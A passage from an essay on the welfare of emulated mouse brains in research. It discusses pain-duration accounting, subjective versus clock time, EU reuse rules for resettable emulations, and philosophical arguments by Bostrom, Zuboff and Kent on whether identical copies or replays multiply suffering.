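- *Excruciating* pain is unbearable even for a short time.

Assessors divide an injury or illness into phases. For each phase, they estimate its length and the probability that the animal is in pain at each of four intensities at any given time. They multiply the two to get the expected hours at each intensity, then add up those hours across phases. They do not combine the four totals into one number.

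The table applies the method to the emulated mouse, using invented figures. In this example, a researcher injures a nerve on the first day of the 700-day run. For the first three days, the assessor estimates a 25 per cent chance of disabling pain, 50 per cent of hurtful pain and 25 per cent of annoying pain. The pain then fades, but in the last phase the mouse still has annoying pain a tenth of the time. None of the pain is excruciating.

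| Phase | Length | Disabling | Hurtful | Annoying | No pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 72 h | 18 h | 36 h | 18 h | 0 h |
| Days 4–30 | 648 h | 0 h | 162 h | 324 h | 162 h |
| Days 31–700 | 16,080 h | 0 h | 0 h | 1,608 h | 14,472 h |
| Whole run, subjective time | 16,800 h | 18 h | 198 h | 1,950 h | 14,634 h |
| Whole run, clock time | 336 h | 0.4 h | 4 h | 39 h | 293 h |

The peak rule would grade this run by its first three days, but about three-quarters of the hours in pain come after the first month. The table clearly shows this pattern, which a category leaves out.

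The method suits integration because an integrated total depends only on the time spent at each intensity. Readers can choose their own weights to turn the hours into a total. If an hour of annoying, hurtful or disabling pain counts as 1, 2 or 3 respectively, the total is 2,400, and annoying pain makes up 81 per cent of it. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the total is 5,730, annoying pain makes up only 34 per cent, and the 18 disabling hours contribute nearly as much as the annoying ones. Someone who rejects adding across intensities can still compare the rows and refuse any run with disabling pain.

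The totals don't show whether eighteen hours of disabling pain came in one unbroken stretch or in eighteen separate hours with full recovery in between, a difference the British guidance treats as important. The longest unbroken stretch is also easy to get from an emulation's log.

The method was built for animals. Assessors must estimate what the animals experience from veterinary evidence, and the method's probabilities are expert judgements. For an emulation, those probabilities would also be conditional on the emulation feeling what a mouse would feel.

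### Does subjective time or clock time count?

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 50. The mouse is in disabling pain for either 18 hours or about 22 minutes, and philosophers disagree about which figure measures its suffering.

The case for subjective time rests on a strong intuition. In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) asks readers to choose between two sessions of equally intense pain, each lasting an hour by the clock. In one, all the processing in the reader's brain runs at twice its normal speed, so the hour is just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee says common sense favours the session at normal speed.

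Jason Schukraft extended this idea to animals in *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), a report for Rethink Priorities. Some animals appear to take in the world faster than people do. A flickering light looks steady to a person at about 60 flashes per second, but a pied flycatcher, a small songbird, still sees the flicker at over 100. If the bird also has more moments of experience per second, it may suffer more in a minute of pain. Schukraft estimated about a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways, but called the area quite speculative because only a handful of studies had directly tested such differences in people and none had in other animals.

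The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the moral step in this argument. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), he accepts that time can feel slower or faster. He examines two theories of what this feeling consists of and argues that neither gives a reason to think that a pain is worse because it feels longer.

People often report that time seemed to slow down during a car accident. On one theory, this happens when a person's thoughts speed up relative to events around them. Mogensen finds it hard to see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster while it lasts. To an emulation whose brain ran at 50 times real time, a laboratory shown by camera at normal speed would seem to move very slowly. But if its simulated body and surroundings ran at the same speed as its brain, nothing would seem slow, however fast the computer was.

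On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it fills more frames. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. The number would matter if each frame were a brief burst of pain with unconsciousness in between, because packing the bursts more closely would fill more of each hour with pain. But the extra harm would then come from the additional clock time in pain, and it would be limited. If the bursts and the gaps each lasted 50 milliseconds, removing every gap would only double the time in pain per hour, so a brain running 50 times faster could not suffer 50 times as much.

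Brain emulations provide the best-known objection to his view. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, engineers replay it on computers at different speeds, with one replay taking under an hour and another taking decades. Each replay goes through the same experiences, and none could tell how fast it was running. Many people conclude that all the lives contain equal happiness and suffering, which would mean that clock time cannot be what counts.

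Mogensen replies that one experience can be worse than another even if the mind having them can't tell them apart. Suppose a simple mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. Each instant of the shorter pain matches an instant of the longer one, so the mind could never tell which it was having, but the longer pain is surely worse.

This example is less decisive for emulations than it looks, because it doesn't specify whether the two-second mind goes through twice as many brain events or the same events at half the speed. Both sides agree that the longer pain is worse in the first case. They disagree only about the second, where the intuition that two seconds are worse is much weaker.

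The Simone argument also has a version that makes no claim about how time feels. In a discussion of an earlier draft, a reader argued that any plausible theory should assign the same amount of pleasure and pain to two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed. Mogensen replied that he had no positive argument against this and had meant to show only that some arguments for it fail. He gives some credence to the view that neither felt duration nor clock time matters in itself. His paper therefore weakens the case for felt duration without establishing that clock time is the right measure. A laboratory could still count subjective hours as a measure of how much pain processing took place, whether or not the hours felt long.

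Lee thinks the stream of experience has no built-in felt length, a more unsettling conclusion than either side's and one that goes against the intuition he starts from. On his view, the stream is a series of very short experiences, each with its own sense of time, and the only felt length a long pain has is how long it seems when the subject looks back. Five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain would then feel the same from the inside, moment for moment. Lee admits this conflicts with common sense and might force ethicists to rethink the idea of an amount of pain. If he is right, a laboratory has no correct total to report for the 700-day run.

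For a run in which the mouse is in pain throughout, the two kinds of duration give these figures:

| Speed ratio | Days of pain in subjective time | Days of pain in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 7 |
| 50 | 700 | 14 |
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 700 | 7,000 (about 19 years) |

If suffering is measured in clock time, a laboratory could reduce an emulation's measured suffering by buying a faster computer, and a slower computer would increase it. The first emulations of mammals would probably run slower than real time. At a speed ratio of 0.01, ten simulated minutes of nerve pain would take almost 17 hours of clock time.

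In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the probability that differences in subjective time experience matter morally across animals at 10 to 30 per cent, and adds that his views are not very stable. Because this is so far from Schukraft's 70 per cent, it would be unwise for a laboratory to report only one kind of duration. Subjective time is the better main figure because it fits the animal guidance and doesn't depend on the hardware. Reporting the speed ratio as well lets readers convert it to physical time.

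The choice between subjective and clock time also matters less for some decisions than for others. If an experiment needs a fixed amount of subjective time, running it faster is no worse for the emulation on the subjective view and better on the clock view, provided that monitoring and pain relief keep up. If a laboratory instead books a computer for two weeks, running the emulation faster causes more suffering on the subjective view and no less on the clock view, so the laboratory should stop the run once it has the data it needs.

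### Pauses, gaps and skipped sleep

A pause adds nothing to an emulation's subjective time. The clock view should ignore pauses too, because it counts only clock time spent in pain. Nor should a pause interrupt a stretch of pain. If an emulated mouse has been ill for 23 subjective hours when the laboratory pauses the run for the night, its illness will have lasted 24 subjective hours one subjective hour after the run resumes.

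Very short pauses complicate the clock view. A reader responding to Mogensen pointed out that slowing a processor's clock mainly lengthens the waits between steps and hardly changes the speed of the signals inside it. If the emulation feels nothing during those waits, a slow run contains little more pain than a fast one, and the clock view would give almost the same answer as the subjective view for ordinary computers. The waits would count if an experience persisted between steps, as a picture stays on a screen until the next refresh, but nobody knows whether it would.

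Mice sleep for roughly half of each day, and a modeller might skip that sleep to save computing time. A 700-day run would then contain only about 350 days of experience. If the sleep would have been painless and neutral, skipping it leaves the total suffering unchanged but doubles the average per computed day. An assessor comparing two runs should therefore use waking hours for both.

The jump also has to reproduce the effects of sleep. If the program restarts the mouse without the night's healing and rest, the mouse wakes as tired as when it fell asleep. After several such nights, the laboratory is running a sleep-deprivation experiment, which would need its own severity grade.

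## What counts as reuse when an emulation can be reset?

A laboratory would seldom need to run an emulated mouse for 700 days without a break. More often it would run the mouse for an hour or a day, reset it to a healthy snapshot and start a different study. The closest rule in animal law covers using the same animal in more than one experiment, and it limits how much a laboratory may put one individual through.

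### The rule for animals

Article 16 of the European Union's Directive, in *Chapter III Procedures*, defines reuse as a new procedure on an animal that has already been through one, when an animal that has never been through any could also serve. Reuse is lawful only if four conditions all hold:

- The actual severity of the earlier procedures was mild or moderate.
- Someone has demonstrated that the animal's general health and well-being are fully restored.
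- The new procedure falls into the mild, moderate or non-recovery category.
- Veterinary advice supports the reuse, taking into account the animal's lifetime experience.

In exceptional circumstances, an authority may waive the first condition after a veterinarian has examined the animal, provided the animal has been through no more than one procedure involving severe pain, distress or equivalent suffering. The other conditions still apply, so the next procedure cannot be severe. Morton reverses the first condition in his paper on scoring suffering. He writes that mild or moderate suffering rules out reuse, but the Directive allows reuse after those two grades.

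*Use, Keeping Alive and Re-use* (2015), a British Home Office advice note, explains how inspectors should read the conditions. An animal counts as restored if it can eat, drink, move and mix with others unaided, and is free of disease, pain and fear, even if it is not normal. In one of the note's examples, a chemical damages a marmoset's brain to imitate Parkinson's disease, and the monkey suffers severely before it recovers with nursing. It remains disabled but stable, and can feed, perch and groom. Testing more drugs on this monkey spares other marmosets the same injury, so the note supports reuse. Because the first use was severe, the government must give specific permission for each reuse.

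Under the note, the veterinarian must also weigh the animal's cumulative suffering, as far as anyone can know it, and the time it has spent in the laboratory. A project licence can cap the number of reuses.

Reuse of laboratory animals is uncommon. The European Commission counted 102,369 reuses among the 8,076,595 uses of animals in 2023, or about 1.3 per cent, down from 156,677 in 2018. About 74 per cent of the reuses were mild and 23 per cent moderate. Another 326 turned out severe, although no one may plan a severe reuse, and the Commission wants national authorities to investigate those cases. Mice accounted for the most reuses (33,557), followed by rabbits (11,962), but reuses made up less than 1 per cent of the uses of mice, compared with 36.7 per cent for dogs and 24.8 per cent for cynomolgus monkeys.

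### Reuse and continued use

A second procedure on the same animal can be *continued use* rather than reuse. European officials use this term, which does not appear in Directive 2010/63/EU, for a single use that extends over several procedures or projects. The National Competent Authorities' *Working document on specific articles in Directive 2010/63/EU* (2011), non-binding guidance from the bodies that apply the Directive, gives the example of a series of drugs tested in one animal. If the researchers need each result from that animal to interpret the next, the series is continued use. If they interpret each result separately, they could have used a different animal for each test, so every test after the first is reuse, even though the animal goes through the same thing in both cases.

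The British note applies the same criterion to a dog with an implant that monitors its heart. The operation and the first drug test are one use, because the drug test needs a dog with an implant. Testing an unrelated drug afterwards is reuse, because the researchers could have operated on another dog.

Whether a procedure counts as reuse or continued use affects its severity grade. *Discussion paper for the purposes of promoting consistent reporting of statistical data* (2016), written by European Commission officials to make national figures comparable, illustrates this with tissue samples taken for genetic testing. If researchers need the sample to choose an animal for their experiment, the sampling and the experiment are one continued use, with a single grade based on the worst moment in either. If the sample was a routine check on a breeding colony and the animal later enters an experiment,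 they are reported as two events, each with its own grade.

When an animal is reused, British assessors grade each use separately and do not combine the grades. The Home Office states that one animal may therefore receive several severity categories in its lifetime. Suppose researchers take blood from a sheep every two months. If they are tracking its hormones, the whole series is one use, and an assessor must ask whether the harm has accumulated. If they only want blood for growing bacteria, every sample after the first is a reuse, and each can be graded mild however many there are.

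The European Commission's 2012 guidance is less strict about this separation, since it lists previous procedures among the factors to consider when grading a reused animal. That would matter for an animal that earlier experiments had sensitised. Resetting an emulation also removes the sensitisation, so even an assessor who followed the guidance would find nothing to add to the severity grade.

### Applying Article 16 to a reset emulation

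Article 16 does not cover emulations, so this section applies it by analogy. Its definition of reuse is hard to apply to them because it requires that an unused animal could also have served. An unused animal has to be bred, housed and paid for, but a laboratory can always get an unused copy of an emulation by loading the snapshot again.

The ability to reset an emulation makes nearly every repeated experiment a case of reuse rather than continued use. Researchers who want to compare two drugs in the same individual must now give one after the other. With an emulated mouse, they could start two instances from one snapshot and give each a different drug. Continued use would remain only in studies of the emulation's history itself, such as those on ageing, learning or drug tolerance.

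It also makes Article 16 easy to avoid. A laboratory that has finished a run can reset the instance, or delete it and start a new one from the same snapshot. Either way, the computer holds the same emulation in the same state. If the laboratory calls the next run a reuse, the third condition forbids a severe procedure. If it calls the run the first use of a new instance, Article 16 does not apply, and the laboratory needs only the ordinary approval for a severe experiment.

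A laboratory that agreed it was reusing an emulation would still meet few obstacles. The second condition, restored health, is the hardest to verify in a living animal because, as Talbot and colleagues found, some signs return to normal much later than others. But after a reset, a program can confirm within seconds that the emulation matches its snapshot. British law forbids the nearest equivalent in animals. According to *Use, Keeping Alive and Re-use*, a laboratory may not operate on a rat to remove a tube from its blood vessel just to keep the rat for further use.

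The condition would still limit repeated testing from a snapshot of a mouse with an untreated nerve injury, because each reset restores the pain and the mouse is never fit for reuse. The laboratory could reply that the injury and the test that follows are one continued use, which needs no recovery in between. But then each use's severity grade would have to include the injury. If the injury was severe, fifty mild tests from that snapshot would appear in the statistics as fifty severe uses, although the mouse was injured only once.

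The first and fourth conditions depend on the animal's past, and a reset erases all trace of it from the emulation. A veterinarian who examines a living mouse can find scars, weight loss or unusual fear. A veterinarian who examines a reset emulation would find the same healthy mouse each time, so he or she would have to rely on the laboratory's log. The veterinarian would also have to decide whether the emulation's "lifetime" includes only the hours since the last reset or every run started from the snapshot.

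The *Discussion paper for the purposes of promoting consistent reporting of statistical data* gives some support to the broader reading. It counts harm from capture and transport as part of an animal's lifetime experience, even though that harm is left out of the severity grade. But a wild fish that suffered in a net is plainly the same fish that later enters an experiment. It is much less clear that an emulation run on Wednesday, after a reset, is the same one that suffered on Tuesday.

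Under the broader reading, the exception for one severe use would become a real limit, because a snapshot could not be reused after two severe runs. A pain laboratory would reach that limit in an afternoon and would need a new emulation. Basing it on a different mouse would mean mapping another brain, which currently requires killing the animal and imaging its brain in thin slices. A strict rule for emulations could therefore lead laboratories to kill more real mice.

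The preamble to the Directive treats reuse as a trade-off in which fewer animals suffer but each one suffers more. Reuse is also limited because earlier experiments can leave an animal unsuitable for later ones. The British note, for example, warns against reusing an animal whose earlier treatment may have damaged its liver, because the new results would be unreliable. Reusing an emulation doesn't spare other animals, since new copies take only computing time, and it doesn't have the same limit, since a reset returns the emulated mouse to its original state before each experiment. Article 16 protects individuals from accumulating harm, but no individual appears to accumulate harm when an emulation is reset.

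### Does a reset remove past harm?

In an article on Sandberg's work, Live Science asks whether it is ethical to make an emulated mind suffer if people can delete its memory of it. The answer depends on which harms the reset removes. Resetting the emulation repairs the injury and erases the memory of the pain, the sensitisation that would have made the next injection worse, and the dread of that injection.

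These benefits can be large. In the earlier example of a 700-day run after a nerve injury, the mouse spent an expected 2,166 hours in pain. Resetting it at the end of day 30 would have prevented 1,608 of those hours, or about three-quarters, but the mouse would already have lived through the other 558.

The disagreement is about those 558 hours. One can argue that the reset cancels them too, because afterwards no one is worse off. The emulation has no injury, bad memory or fear, and it will behave exactly as if the experiment had never taken place. If harm consists in making an individual's life go worse from then on, there is no harm left to record.

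People's attitudes to their own pain give this argument some support. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had already had a ten-hour operation or was about to have one lasting an hour. Either would be done without anaesthetic, and he would be made to forget it afterwards. Parfit would much rather learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation. But this preference depends on whether the pain is past or still to come, and the ten-hour operation contains more suffering. An assessor is always judging someone else's suffering, and a person choosing for a stranger would have good reason to pick the one-hour operation.

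Memory-blocking drugs offer a closer comparison to resetting an emulation. Sedatives such as midazolam can stop a patient from forming memories but do little to relieve pain, so doctors usually combine them with painkillers for painful procedures. In the early twentieth century, some doctors gave women in labour a mixture of morphine and scopolamine known as twilight sleep. Many of the women cried out and thrashed during the birth but remembered little of it. Supporters called the method painless, judging it by what the women remembered. A patient would rightly object if she learned that a surgeon planned to use only the memory-blocking drug, even though she would wake up with no complaint.

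The animal rules also count pain that the subject will never remember. Killing a mouse after an experiment ends its memories, sensitisation and fear of the next injection, but an assessor still grades what it went through before it died. Anyone who proposed a lower grade for a reset emulation would have to explain why loading a healthy snapshot cancels earlier suffering when killing the subject does not. The peak rule is another reason not to lower the grade, since it makes no reduction for recovery.

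The better view is that a reset prevents later harm but does not undo past harm. A reset should count as a refinement, like good nursing after surgery, and the laboratory should record in full the hours before it. This assumes only that pain is bad while it lasts, which Kahneman's example of the man with amnesia and the faulty toaster makes hard to deny.

A reset can also make an experiment more severe, because it removes habituation as well as sensitisation. Suppose restraint is moderately stressful for a mouse on the first day and only mildly stressful after some practice. Thirty runs from a snapshot saved before the practice would contain thirty moderately stressful days. Saving the snapshot after the practice would avoid most of that stress.

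The marmoset example involves a similar choice. A laboratory could damage the emulated monkey's brain once, wait for it to recover, save a snapshot and start every drug test from there. Or it could return to the healthy snapshot and cause the damage again before each test, repeating the severe phase every time. If each run counts as the first use of a new instance, Article 16 does not distinguish between the two methods, but the general duty to refine experiments would favour the first.

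### Two hundred mild studies from one snapshot

Suppose a laboratory saves one healthy emulated mouse and uses it for 200 unrelated studies, resetting it after each. Each study lasts one subjective day and causes mild pain throughout. Because the studies differ, the dispute over whether identical runs count separately does not arise. Every method of counting gives 200 days of mild pain, but the methods differ in whether they attribute all 200 days to the same mouse.

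| How the laboratory counts | Entry in animal-style statistics | Days of pain per subject | If the tenth study turns out severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mild uses | 1 first use, 199 reuses | nobody adds them up | the other 190 need exceptional permission |
| One subject with a long history | 1 first use, 199 reuses | 200 | the same, and a veterinarian weighs the whole history |
| 200 short-lived subjects | 200 first uses | 1 | the other 190 go ahead |

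Counting the studies as 200 mild uses is closest to British practice for animals. Each use gets its own grade, each earlier grade is mild, and the mouse is fully restored every time, so the studies meet all the conditions for reuse. The method is simple and needs no theory of identity. But the record would look just as harmless after 200,000 studies, because only the number of reuses would rise.

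If the emulation is counted as one subject with a long history, it is like a single mouse that has spent 200 days in pain, more than a quarter of a 700-day life. A veterinarian would probably refuse to approve a two-hundredth experiment on a living mouse. Even so, this method might not raise the severity grade. Under the British rules, a series of mild harms can stay mild if the pain resolves completely between them and the animal does not become sensitised, and a reset guarantees both. Readers would see the cumulative harm only if the report also gave the number of days in pain.

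The third method holds that the reset ends one subject and starts another. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes a relevant theory from Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who argued in 2015 that personal identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. On this theory, all 200 runs continue the life of the mouse in the snapshot, but the run in the fifty-eighth study does not continue the run in the fifty-seventh, because it inherits nothing from it. Each run is a separate branch that contains one bad day.

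That picture fits what happens in the computer better than the picture of a single mouse with a long history. No stage of the emulation ever has more than one day of pain behind it, and none becomes more worn down than another. Someone who identifies the mouse with its lasting character rather than a chain of memories could still say that the same mouse suffers each time. Sandberg has not settled such questions. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about his paper, lists among them the moral and legal status of parallel emulations and what it means to "kill" one version while others keep running.

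If the branches are separate subjects, the relevant safeguard is the duty to use as few animals as possible, rather than Article 16. A committee could then ask why the laboratory needs 200 subjects and whether 50 would do. It would still have to consider whether spreading 200 days of mild pain over 200 subjects is better than having one subject endure them all.

The choice of method matters most when something goes wrong. If two laboratories load the same file and the tenth study at each unexpectedly causes severe pain, the laboratory that treats its runs as reuses needs exceptional permission to continue, and a second severe result would end all further use of that mouse. The laboratory that treats each run as a new subject can start the eleventh study the same afternoon.

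## Do copies and replays multiply the harm?

The 200 studies in the last example all differed. Now suppose a laboratory runs one study twice, from the same snapshot, with the same inputs and the same random numbers. In both runs, the emulated mouse goes through the same six hours with an injured nerve, and every simulated spike is identical. Philosophers disagree about whether the second run adds another six hours of pain or none.

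European law gives no guidance on how to count two identical runs of a mouse emulation, because no two living mice are identical. An assessor who followed the official statistics by analogy would count both. Each run would get the same severity grade, since the mouse fares equally badly in both, so the dispute is only about the total amount of suffering.

### Divergent copies, exact duplicates and exact replays

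*Divergent copies* start from the same snapshot but then receive different inputs or random numbers. The 200 emulated mice in the first section were divergent copies because each received its own dose of a drug. Once the dose reaches the simulated brain, each mouse has its own experiences, and a laboratory should count it as a separate subject, much as it counts littermates. *Exact duplicates* run side by side and match at every step. An *exact replay* repeats a finished run step for step.

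Copies can match for a while and then diverge. Suppose that in those 200 runs the first hour after the nerve injury was the same for every mouse, and the drugs came next. On the *duplication view*, two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one, so the experiment contained 1,200 hours of experience with an injured nerve. On the *unification view*, identical runs contain a single experience between them. The shared hour counts once and the other five count separately for each mouse, which gives 1,001 hours.

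Laboratories would have ordinary reasons to run exact copies. A researcher who wants a measurement that nobody saved could replay the run and record it, which may be cheaper than storing everything the first time. Engineers could run the same program on several machines to catch hardware faults.

Copies that should match can also diverge by accident. When processors split up a long sum, they may add the numbers in a different order each time and round the result differently, and in a network of firing neurons a tiny difference can grow. A laboratory that claims an exact replay should compare the states of the two runs, because using the same settings does not guarantee that they match.

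### Bostrom's case for duplication

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two views and defended duplication. He treated the question separately from personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience. An assessor can therefore ask how much pain there was without settling whether the copies are the same mouse.

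Bostrom's ethical argument starts with someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If the copy adds no pain, there seems to be no moral reason not to make it. He finds this hard to believe, and finds it equally far-fetched that torturing a person could become less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere.

Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes will somewhere have produced a brain in every possible state, including every state of pain. Those pains exist whatever anyone does, and on the unification view another brain in the same state adds no further pain, so nobody can ever cause pain.

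Counting identical experiences only once, however often they occur, would also undermine scientific evidence. Telescopes show that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few deceived observers will read 3.1 degrees instead. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence only because far more observers get the true value than a false one. Under that rule, the two readings would be equally common, and neither would be evidence of the true temperature.

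The infinite universe is also a problem for Bostrom's own view, because if infinitely many copies of a pain already exist, one more leaves the total infinite. In a mailing list reply, Bruno (2008) called the argument wishful thinking and said that ethics survives because some experiences are relatively rarer than others. But giving more weight to experiences that occur more often is already a way of counting copies, so it concedes much of what the duplication view claims.

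Bostrom also appeals to intuition against unification. If it were true, he writes, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. Likewise, emulating a mouse in Leuven would add no pain if a laboratory in Tokyo had run the same program a year earlier, even if neither laboratory had heard of the other. A defender of unification can answer that the pain is as real in Leuven as in Tokyo, but that it is one pain occurring in two places. This answer avoids the odd result that brains stop producing experience, but it still makes the harm of an experiment depend on events with no causal connection to it.

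### When one computer becomes two

Bostrom then asked when one experience becomes two. He imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. An engineer divides every wire lengthwise with an imaginary plane, slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane, and pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program.

Imagining a plane that divides the circuits in half changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves two machines that already work independently. So the experience must double when insulation is placed between the halves. Before then, if something had blocked one half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the other half. Afterwards it could not, and each half would have responded to its own inputs. On this account, whether there are one or two minds depends partly on what the circuits would have done in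 other circumstances.

The engineer could also add perfect insulation to the computer one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, because a gate is too simple to have any. Once the doubled part is large enough to support an experience by itself, a fragment of the original experience exists twice.

Alternatively, the engineer could put leaky insulation everywhere at once, so that signals cross it with some probability, and slowly make it less leaky. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one degree of leakiness at which a whole second mind appears. He proposes that the quantity of experience rises smoothly as the leakiness falls, so that a machine might contain, say, 1.78 identical experiences.

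The same reasoning applies to a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output, and by luck every gate does so throughout a run. Such a computer might produce 0.85 of an experience. If the quantity of a pain fell from 1 to 0.3, the pain would feel exactly the same to the subject, but Bostrom holds that there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one subject suffers instead of two.

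He concedes that one could instead call the number of experiences in such cases indeterminate. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still lists as an open question whether equally intense pains could differ in degree of consciousness. Ordinary chips are so reliable that fractional experiences from faulty parts would hardly affect an assessor's count.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a computer that simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors creates three consciousnesses. Bostrom's test suggests that this depends on when the votes happen. The three machines run one mind if they vote after every step and all continue from the majority answer, because none of them acts independently, but they run three minds if each finishes the whole run alone before they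 vote. On the duplication view, an engineer could therefore cut the total pain in such an experiment by two-thirds by having the machines vote after every step instead of only at the end.

That result also exposes a weakness in the test. In Bostrom's example, no current crosses the imaginary plane even before the insulation goes in. The insulation therefore changes nothing that happens in the wires, yet by this test it doubles the amount of pain. Anyone who thinks an experience depends only on what actually happens will reject that conclusion.

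### Zuboff's case for unification

Arnold Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) gives the fullest defence of the opposite view. Zuboff asks readers to imagine that a scientist has removed their brain and placed it at one end of a table, with an exact duplicate at the other. The scientist feeds both brains the same signals, so both have the same experience. The scientist then swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, too quickly to disturb the activity in either.

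After the first swap, it seems natural to say that you have stayed where you were, since most of your brain is still there. The second, third and fourth swaps each change as little as the first. But after the fourth, all the matter of each brain is at the other end of the table, just as if the scientist had carried the whole brains across, in which case you would surely have moved too. Zuboff thinks that where you are can't depend on how the matter reached its final arrangement. He concludes that there was only ever one experience, which occurred equally in both brains.

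Zuboff compares an experience to a novel to explain how one thing can be in two places. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* on a shelf are still one novel with one hero, and burning one copy leaves both intact. He applies the same reasoning across time, so an experience that recurred billions of years later would be numerically the same experience. On this view, an exact replay, like an exact duplicate, adds no further experience.

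Bostrom replies that the swaps raise a puzzle about persons but not about experiences. At every stage there are two working brains, each with its own stream of experience, whether or not we say the brains have changed places. The comparison with a novel can also support the duplication view. A novel is one work in many copies, but when two people read it at the same time there are two readings, and pain seems more like a reading than like the novel. Zuboff needs an independent reason to treat pain like the novel, and the swaps provide one only for readers who already think that a single subject must be in one place or the other.

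His other main argument is statistical. If your existence required one particular piece of matter, it would have depended on one sperm cell among some 200 million reaching the egg first, at your conception and at each of your ancestors'. Someone who finds a thousand coins lying heads up should suspect that they are double-headed, and Zuboff thinks you should likewise suspect that any conscious being would have been you. He concludes that all conscious beings are one person. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* attributes the same view to his work as recently as 2025. Even if he is right, one person could still have many separate pains, so the argument does not show that a replay is harmless.

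### Could a replica count for less than a full subject?

Identical runs of an emulation could count for more than one run but less than the full number. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines that researchers scan and emulate the brain of Alice, a dying 21-year-old. Her emulation lives a good life in a rich virtual world, cut off from the outside world. The researchers can run this life *N* times, in parallel or one after another, with the same random numbers each time, or they can emulate *N* different people once each.

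Kent calls the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing *replication futility*, and the view that it adds something, but less than new lives would, *replication inferiority*. Replication futility does not require the unification view, since someone can believe that each run has its own experiences and still think the repeats have no value. But the unification view does lead to futility, and Kent takes the unification view seriously. He reasons that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of physical systems doing the processing should not matter. He also points out that one can describe an ordinary computer as several parallel ones by mentally dividing each wire. Bostrom would answer that dividing the wires creates independent machines if the parts are insulated from each other, but not if the division is imaginary.

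Kent sees no good reason to treat parallel and successive runs differently. If copies far apart in space shared one experience but successive copies did not, the number of experiences would depend on whether light could have travelled from one run to the other. An assessor who accepts this argument should give an exact duplicate and an exact replay the same weight.

Kent leans towards inferiority. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices is less good than creating a billion different people. He would welcome an extra year of emulated life, but his gratitude for exact repeats of that year would be "at best muted". He admits that the usual explanation for declining value does not apply here. People tire of oranges, so the eleventh is worth less to them than the first, but nobody tires of Alices they never meet, and no Alice remembers the others.

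All of this concerns good lives and carries over poorly to pain. A more varied world may be more interesting, but a toothache is just as bad if someone has had the same one before. Kent also suggests the intuition may come from a sense of fairness, since Alice would receive many lives while other people received none. For suffering, fairness would count against repetition, because if the copies are all Alice, running her torment a hundred times puts the whole burden on one person.

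Kent's discussion of noise makes it hard to draw a sharp line between identical and different runs. Suppose two runs of an emulated life differ only in that, once or twice, one spot in the visual field briefly has a slightly different shade. If an exact repeat adds nothing, so small a difference can hardly give the second run full value, so near-exact repeats should add almost nothing. But then it is unclear where the discount should stop. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and asks the same about cows and sheep. Two hundred inbred mice in identical cages, all with the same injury, would also be very much alike, and no ethics committee would accept their similarity as a reason to count fewer of them.

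A defender of the unification view can avoid this by discounting only experiences that are exactly the same, but the discount then disappears abruptly when anything changes. A laboratory can verify whether two runs performed the same computation, but not whether they produced the same experience. Some differences between runs, such as one extra spike in a neuron that has no effect on consciousness, may leave the experience unchanged. The number of distinct computations is therefore an upper limit on the number of experiences the unification view would count.

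### From torture to random noise

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, tests these views on a series of five cases:

- **A.** Someone kidnaps John Smith, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind as though nothing had happened.
- **B.** A computer simulates his brain under torture for ten seconds, over and over again.
- **C.** The computer has saved every time step of that simulation on disk. It loads each one into memory in turn and overwrites it with the next.
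- **D.** The same as C, but with the saved steps encrypted and the key lost. The key is short, and only one possible decryption makes sense.
- **E.** The same as D, but with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data itself.

The post takes it as certain that A is wrong and that E is harmless, because E amounts to writing random bytes to memory. Yet each case seems to differ from its neighbour only in technical detail. So either A is acceptable, or two neighbouring cases differ morally.

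According to the post, the cases are not absurdly far beyond present technology. Saving one byte for each of about 120 trillion synapses every millisecond would produce 120 petabytes of data per second.

Case B already raises the dispute over replays, because the simulation repeats. In C, the computer loads each state from the disk, so altering one state would not change the next. Bostrom does not discuss recordings, but by his test, loading the states does not carry out the computation. In several replies to the post, commenters also draw the line between B and C, arguing that the torture took place when the computer first calculated the states.

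| View | First simulation | Exact rerun | Loading the saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, with Bostrom's test | harm | the same harm again | probably no more harm |
| Unification | harm | no more harm | no more harm |
| Replication inferiority | harm | some further harm | at most some further harm |

Lookup tables make the line between B and C hard to draw. Instead of computing what a neuron does, a program can look up the answer in a table prepared earlier. One commenter imagines tables for a single logic gate, a neuron, a brain region and finally the whole brain. Using a table for a logic gate is plainly computing, while using one for a whole brain is much like playing a recording. No step in between looks like the point where the experience stops. Real emulations would use such tables to save time.

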